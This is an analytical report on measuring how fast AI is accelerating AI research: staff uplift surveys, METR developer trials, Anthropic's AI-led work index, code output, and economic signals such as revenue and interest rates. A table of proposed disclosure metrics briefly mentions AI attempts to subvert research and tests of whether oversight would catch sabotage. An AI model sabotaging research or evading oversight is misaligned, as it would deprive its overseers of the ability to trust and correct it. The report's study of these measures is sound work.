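Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them cover more than coding. An earlier Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. In March 2026, the median in a company survey was 4. By November, Cotra wrote, staff were informally reporting about 12.

These figures do not form a reliable trend, because the respondents and questions changed. METR (2026) notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the Mythos survey polled 130 people on Slack. METR also suspects that people tend to report speed when the company wants to know about value. If AI takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken two days by hand, it has in one sense saved two days, but the project gains much less if the researcher would never have spent two days on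 the chart.

METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. For three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One question was how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as replacements.

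Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had estimated such gains in the past. The sample was also far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the heaviest AI users may have been especially likely to reply.

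Respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The amount above 1 had therefore more than tripled in a year, but they expected it to grow by only half in the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, that amount doubles every five months. If the project is right, these workers expected growth to slow just as AI's help was becoming most important.

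Anthropic used a different kind of survey in its February 2026 risk report. It asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought it could. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which appeared in May, found several faults:

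- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%," so somebody who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify, which could have put pressure on them to lower it.
- The survey's opening told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. A heading described abilities that "we don't expect to see."

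One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, mainly because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

Even a better survey would have asked the wrong question for judging takeoff speed. METR points out that AI could make research much faster by handling all the code, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the research direction.

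### Work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic measure. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

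By August 2026, AI led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it.

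One weakness of the index is that Claude rated its own role in the tasks. A panel of people could check this by rating a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Another is that the index has a threshold for how much of a task AI must do. A small improvement can move a task from just under the threshold to over it, and many tasks may cross at about the same time.

The index is only loosely related to speed. Suppose, for example, that the percentages refer to researchers' time, supervising an AI-led task takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, and 10% of the work is no faster than before. The remaining 64% is collaborative.

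| Speedup on collaborative work | Overall speedup of researchers |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 |

The collaborative work matters more here than the AI-led work. If AI had led 1% of the work in February and doubled researchers' speed on the 89% where it collaborated, they would already have been 1.8 times as fast. Raising the AI-led share from 1% to 26% then makes them only about a fifth faster, much less than the index suggests.

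Forecasters have nevertheless begun to extrapolate it. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But two data points cannot determine the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, whereas if the odds of AI leading a task grow by the same factor again, the share reaches 92% by then. Anthropic's next published value should rule out one of these projections, and it will give much better evidence of the rate of automation than the first two did.

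### The developer trials

Randomized trials can measure AI's effect without relying on anyone's impressions. In the best-known one, which METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects for $150 an hour. They described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

In METR's (2025) trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval from 2% to 39% longer), but believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR thought the more robust lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI," and suspected that the slowdown might not generalize. The trial tested models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it remains the best evidence of how wrong self-reports can be.

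METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

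METR considers these results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, which one developer compared to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some therefore refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

This removes the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose ten tasks take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% for seven of them and by 80% for the other three. The true average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this even among the tasks that developers did submit. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks they had expected it to speed up substantially,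 compared with 6% overall.

Other problems grew as AI improved. Developers started working on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

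The refusals show that developers value AI much more than they did, but they aren't a reliable indicator of speedup, because participants in the first trial also liked using AI while it was slowing them down. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, and trials with a fixed list of tasks. Assigning developers this way would stop them from withholding particular tasks, though people who depend on AI might still refuse to join. Even a perfect trial would have to take place inside an AI company to measure the feedback loop, since open-source programming doesn't involve waiting for chips or deciding what to train.

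### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Without trials, researchers must infer the speedup from what companies release. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) works out what this implies for research in a note that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, uplift is the square root of the factor by which code increases, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.83. He then varies how easily code can replace other work.

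| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, because the amount of code reflects both how fast coding has become and how researchers have responded. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will not want much more of it. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would spend the time saved on other tasks. Researchers will spend most of their time producing code if it is a good substitute, so a smaller gain in speed would explain the same output. Kwa therefore prefers code output to coding speed as an indicator. The uplift is this stable partly by luck, because it varies least when code has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close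 to eightfold.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly useless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because AI makes it fun. Anthropic's contributors build products as well as models, so part of the increase may be unrelated to research.

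Some errors make the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central figure is 2.5, which allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. This figure is plausible, but the evidence would also fit 1.6.

Code output is more useful for tracking changes in uplift than for estimating it at one date. Anthropic's figure was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 in the second. If the code was equally wordy throughout, wordiness doesn't affect comparisons between quarters, and uplift from coding rose by about 80% in half a year, with most of the growth coming by the first quarter of 2026.

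### From researcher uplift to overall progress

A twofold or threefold uplift speeds up AI progress by much less, because experiments need chips and better models also come from larger training runs. To get from uplift to research output, Kwa uses the same exponents as Tadepalli, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt. With compute on its old path, the gains shrink at each stage:

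| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 |
| Research output | 1.8 |
| Overall progress, if software supplied half of the earlier growth | 1.4 |

The table ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would reduce the last two figures over time.

Experts disagree sharply about how much a given uplift in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about 40x. Redwood Research was very skeptical and guessed that about 5x would be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8x. If progress rises as a fixed power of labor, the same survey answer implies very different speedups under these estimates.

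| Source | Uplift needed to double progress | Pace if uplift is 4 | Pace if uplift is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Directly measuring the change in overall progress avoids this problem. It includes every bottleneck and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity, but things other than AI can also speed up progress. Lorica reports a tentative METR estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the rough doubling at Anthropic. If so, AI alone has raised the pace of progress there to 1.8 times its old level. That speedup would require an uplift of about 4 under Redwood Research's conversion, 6 under the AI Futures Project's and 23 under Anthropic's. A trustworthy measurement of uplift at Anthropic could show which conversion is closest, and so how much further progress would speed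 up if uplift doubled again.

### Which measures moved first

The figures for Anthropic come from one company over about a year, but they allow a rough comparison of timing.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor (2021–2024 = 1) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.0 | – | – |
| Uplift that staff reported | – | 4 | – | – | About 12 |
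| Share of work that AI led | – | Under 1% | – | 26% | – |
| Pace of progress | Begins to rise | – | – | Just below 2 | About 2 |

Code output had already risen when the acceleration began, and it rose most steeply soon afterward. A leading indicator would follow this pattern, but causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so code output and the acceleration may have been largely unrelated at first. The share of work that AI led was still close to zero several months after the acceleration began, so it was a lagging indicator of that event. It could still be a leading indicator of a later stage, in which AI researchers work with little supervision and only the supply of chips limits their numbers.

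The table also suggests that AI can speed up research considerably before it leads much of the work. A government that waited to act until AI led half of a company's research would probably be acting more than a year after the acceleration began.

### What companies could disclose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI's role in AI research, its effect on progress, and people's ability to oversee it. They say no metric is reliable alone and that the metrics work best in combination. As of late 2026, outsiders can see only some of them.

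| Metric | What is public |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Many results, mostly for software engineering |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | A few studies, including METR's |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage | Some experiments, seldom on a company's real systems |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | Many results in system cards |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | Outside estimates |
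| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Occasional surveys |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No regular figures |
| How researchers spend their time | No regular figures |
| Defects in AI's work, by amount of human review | No regular figures |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partial, such as how many agent actions Anthropic blocks |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Rough headcounts from sites such as LinkedIn |
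| Division of compute among activities | One week of Anthropic's use in July 2026, and OpenAI's growth figure for coding |
| Compute as a share of research spending | No regular figures |
| What AI may do without human approval | No regular figures |

The public metrics mostly describe what models can do, while the hidden ones mostly describe how companies use them. Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful, because it would show whether coding is still a large part of their work and whether review is replacing it. It would also directly test Kwa's assumptions. Companies could collect this data with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, though this would raise privacy concerns and miss time spent thinking away from a computer.

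Some of the metrics, such as research headcount, would be easy to misread. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable as AI multiplies what each can do, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before AI could do the whole job. Headcount would then give almost no warning of full automation.

Toner and colleagues draw on a July 2025 CSET workshop whose participants included AI company staff, forecasters and skeptics of a fast takeoff. They divide their indicators into broad abilities, benchmarks for AI research and signs from inside companies. The research benchmarks are arranged in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that AI might reach those only shortly before it could automate everything. They therefore suggest measuring how long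 AI takes to move from one level to the next.

They rate three indicators as both valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace at which training techniques improve, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. The first has since become hard to measure, as METR found when it ran out of long tasks. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic provides some information on the second. METR also saw the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and its forecasts for a future model.

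Toner and colleagues also doubt that better data would end the argument, because people who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify, while people who expect an explosion can treat any remaining bottleneck as temporary. In one of their scenarios, the "expanding pie," AI keeps taking over existing tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do. In another, AI automates all the research and progress still fizzles out, because each improvement yields too little to produce the next. The share of work that AI leads would approach 100% in that case, as it would in an explosion, so only the pace of progress would distinguish the two.

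Anthropic could better detect whether the range of research work is expanding by calculating its index both on the tasks from July 2026 and on a new sample drawn every few months. If AI came to lead nearly all of the old tasks but its share of the new samples leveled off, people would still be finding work that AI could not lead. If both shares kept rising, people would be running out of such work.

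Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like these, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. These evaluators could repeat the ratings without relying on Claude and compare the results with how researchers spend their time.

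## Economic signals

AI companies withhold much of the evidence about AI's role in research, but governments publish economic statistics on a fixed schedule. However, output, productivity and wages lag AI's capabilities, so they might only confirm a takeoff already under way. AI companies' revenue and interest rates could move earlier, because customers pay for AI before it changes total output and investors try to anticipate its effects.

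### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American data for early signs of an "economic singularity," a point after which AI and information technology would make growth rise rapidly. Cheaper computing would cause one only if information capital, such as computers and software, could replace the other inputs to production, including labor, energy and materials, easily enough.

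If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, producers keep shifting toward the input that is improving fastest. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and growth accelerates because capital produces more capital. If the elasticity is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy. Nordhaus (2017), an earlier version of the article, simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with capital improving by 10% a year, and growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. It also ran six tests on data up to about 2015.

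| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slowly falling ratio since 1960 | Negative |
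| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | A slow rise | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, in case official figures miss gains within it | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The published article seems to have used a slightly different set of tests. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, lists tests of whether capital is becoming very cheap and whether wages are accelerating, both of which failed. The wage test is consistent with Nordhaus's simulation, in which wages soar even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, because total income grows so fast.

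Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He dated it to when growth passes 20% a year, which in his simulation happens around when capital's share passes 80%. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would pass 80% in about 2100. The trend in information capital implied a later date.

These dates are much less reliable than the test results, because they extend slow trends in a straight line while the theory predicts a curve. They also depend heavily on the elasticity. In a model like his, raising capital's share from 40% to 80% requires the following growth in effective capital per worker:

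| Elasticity of substitution | Required growth in effective capital per worker |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 360 million-fold |
| 1.25 | About 7,800-fold |
| 2 | 36-fold |

Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the actual elasticity from 1, and he saw no reason for it to stay constant. AI that could do most office work would presumably raise it. His tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by 2015, but his data would look the same even if software were going to drive a fast takeoff in the 2030s.

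### The Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned this exercise into a monthly tracker with 12 indicators, chosen to show direct economic effects instead of more speculative leading signals. It kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because its predicted direction is unclear. The ratio could rise at first if companies build up capital before automation raises output much, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more.

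The additions include energy use, interest rates and two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains. The supply-chain measures show how much of a dollar spent on, say, electronics goes to capital instead of labor, counting every supplier. A reading of 100% would mean machines were making machines with no human labor at any stage.

For each indicator, the lab estimates the range of values to expect if the series had hovered around its 2010 level. A one-year average at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts against takeoff. The readings as of June 2026 were:

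| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labor productivity; real interest rates; both supply-chain measures; total energy use |
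| Evidence against | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of the 12 indicators showed at least mild evidence, but two or three would have done so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. Both strong readings come from series that were already rising before modern AI. The lab counts a persistent trend as evidence because it compares each series with a flat line. That comparison makes sense for judging whether the economy is moving toward one run by machines, but it doesn't show that the movement has sped up. The output and productivity series, which should move most in an impact takeoff, were all neutral.

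### Growth, productivity and labor's share in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single strong quarter means little because growth varies widely from one quarter to the next. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth rising from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then falling to 0.2% by the end of that year. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports estimates of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

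Productivity shows even less sign of a takeoff. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Labor's share of income is more striking, with pay and benefits making up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), which also gives the third-quarter figure.

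AI may be responsible for some of this growth without having automated anything. Money spent on building a data center counts toward output even if the chips inside prove useless. If spending on AI facilities rose from 2% to 3% of the economy in one year, it would add about a percentage point to that year's growth, minus spending on imported chips. If it then stayed at 3%, it would add almost nothing further. Investment was one of the main reasons for the strong third quarter, so the 4.3% growth partly reflects what companies expect AI to do.

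Labor's share can also fall for reasons other than automation. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, but strong demand or weak competition can raise profits too. Nordhaus warned that capital's measured share includes depreciation, income from housing and some income that is really pay for work. A record low that continues a 25-year trend is weaker evidence than a sudden drop would be. A falling labor share combined with accelerating productivity would be harder to explain without automation, but productivity has not accelerated so far.

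Growth figures are a poor early warning of takeoff because they are noisy, but they would confirm explosive growth fairly quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030, and in the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. If quarterly growth typically strays two points from its average, an extra half point would take about 64 quarters, or 16 years, to stand out clearly, while an extra five points would stand out in a single quarter.

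### AI company revenue

Revenue responds sooner than total output does. Todd calls it his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers spend their own money only if they expect something useful in return, and the revenue also pays for more computing power. In the spring of 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated how fast the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had been growing:

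| Period | Growth in combined revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2-fold |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold |
| Early 2026, at an annual rate | 8-fold |

The apparent acceleration could come from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company's revenue triples every year and another's grows tenfold, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises even though neither company's does.

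| Year | A | B | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 21 | – |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 3.3-fold |
| 2 | 180 | 100 | 280 | 4.0-fold |
| 3 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,540 | 5.5-fold |

Total revenue grows faster only because B makes up more of it. If B also won some of its revenue by taking customers from A, its growth should slow once few are left. Todd therefore wanted to see what happened after Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. If Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year, the whole field would have accelerated, but if it slowed to OpenAI's rate, the apparent acceleration would have been temporary.

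Anthropic's revenue grew even faster for a while, tripling in one quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by 81, but Todd thought that pace was unlikely to last because there wasn't enough computing power.

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI will automate coding. Lifland and colleagues found that a leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolate revenue from capability instead of time so that the forecast can account for a slowdown in data center construction or a feedback loop in research. If this relationship holds, revenue would grow tenfold a year at 15 points a year and about 22-fold at 20 points, so a change in the pace of progress should produce a proportionally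 larger change in revenue growth.

They still give revenue less weight than uplift, because it is unclear how much revenue a company would have when it first automated its coding. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The dependence on computing power seriously weakens revenue as an indicator of a software feedback loop. A company whose AI had become an excellent researcher might move chips from customers to its own research, and its revenue growth would then slow just as a capabilities takeoff began.

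The price of computing power could reveal such a shift, since chips would become more valuable whether customers or researchers used them. Todd notes that rental prices for a given chip had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026. An Nvidia H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. He thinks the price might approach office workers' wages, about $50 an hour, if AI could fully replace them. But a surge in demand for coding agents or a shortage of chips would also raise prices, so a few months of increases cannot show that a takeoff is near.

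### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have a strong incentive to anticipate a takeoff. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors' expectations should affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should raise long-term rates, because borrowers must offer more to attract savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth could raise them while higher interest rates or extinction risk could lower them.

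The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1%, the rule gives these rates:

| Expected growth per year | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
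| 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 7% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Chow and colleagues use the middle column, where explosive growth of 30% a year raises the interest rate from 2% to 31%. The rate on a ten-year bond reflects average expected growth over the bond's life. If investors were certain of 1% growth for eight years and 30% for the last two, average growth would be 6.8% and the ten-year rate 7.8%. Comparing bonds of different lengths could therefore show when investors expected growth to take off, and even how abruptly. In practice, investors would disagree about the date, which would make a sudden takeoff look gradual.

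Actual rates are far below these levels. In mid-July 2026, 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded 3.05%, the highest yield since the government reintroduced them in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). If σ is 1, that yield implies growth of about 2% a year for three decades.

This shows that investors are not confident of an imminent takeoff, but they may still consider one possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance that, within ten years, AI will make a bond's payout worthless to them, either by causing extinction or by making everyone so rich that extra money no longer matters. If nothing else changes, the bond loses 10% of its value, and its yield rises from 2% to only about 3.1%. With a 50% chance, the yield would be 9.3%. A rise in yields caused by a moderate probability of takeoff would therefore be easy to mistake for the ordinary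 effect of budget deficits or war. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the United States announced new tariffs and after its war with Iran began.

### Evidence and objections

Chow and colleagues found that high real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher rates. But these data cover growth differences of only a few percentage points, and nobody can check whether the relationship holds at 30% growth.

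More direct tests measure how bonds respond to AI news, and the results so far contradict the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major models. Average Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

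If the results are taken at face value, investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also consider less paradoxical explanations. AI's profits might go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of the money and buy bonds. AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that bond prices alone cannot show what investors expect from it.

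Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They studied the natural rate of interest, roughly the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances pass. Their estimates rose by about one percentage point from 2020 or 2021 to 2025, but fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points during three-day windows around 26 AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the remainder a puzzle. Short windows can miss news that investors absorb gradually, but much of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew wide attention to AI. A Reuters columnist nevertheless suggested that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to AI spending plans.

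In theory, interest rates might not rise even if investors expected a takeoff. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want, extra money could remain just as valuable to them when they are rich. Uncertainty about growth also encourages saving. With σ at 0.5, raising the standard deviation of annual growth from 2% to 10% would lower the real rate by about 1.9 points in Chow and colleagues' formula, nearly cancelling the effect of an extra point of expected growth.

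Even central bankers disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Nobody can measure an indicator's lead time without first knowing which way it should move. A rise of several points in long-term real rates across many countries, without new wars or deficits, would be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary. Ordinary movements are almost uninformative, and low rates don't show that takeoff is far away.

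### Lead times for two kinds of takeoff

The same series can be too late for a capabilities takeoff and early for an impact takeoff.

| Signal | Capabilities takeoff | Impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Uncertain, because companies may keep their best models and chips for research | Probably leads |
| Price of computing power | Could lead or coincide | Probably leads |
| Investment in computers and software | Could lead, since companies need chips for research | Probably leads, with a risk of false alarms |
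| Real interest rates | Could lead if investors foresee it | Could lead, but direction uncertain |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Lags a software takeoff, but could lead one that depends on robots building chip factories | Could lead |
| Output and productivity | Lag | Coincide |
| Labor's share of income | Lags | Coincides or lags |

These judgments rest on theory, because none of the signals has yet preceded a takeoff. Revenue is the most plausible leading indicator of an impact takeoff, because it has already grown many times over while national productivity has hardly changed. But that could also mean that AI will remain a large industry in an otherwise ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the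 economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Rising productivity in industries that had adopted AI would help settle that disagreement, but better capability scores would do little.

Even perfect economic data would come too late to signal a fast capabilities takeoff. If AI went from replacing human researchers to superintelligence in six months, the Bureau of Economic Analysis would publish about two quarterly growth figures in that time, and at least one would mostly cover the months before the takeoff began.
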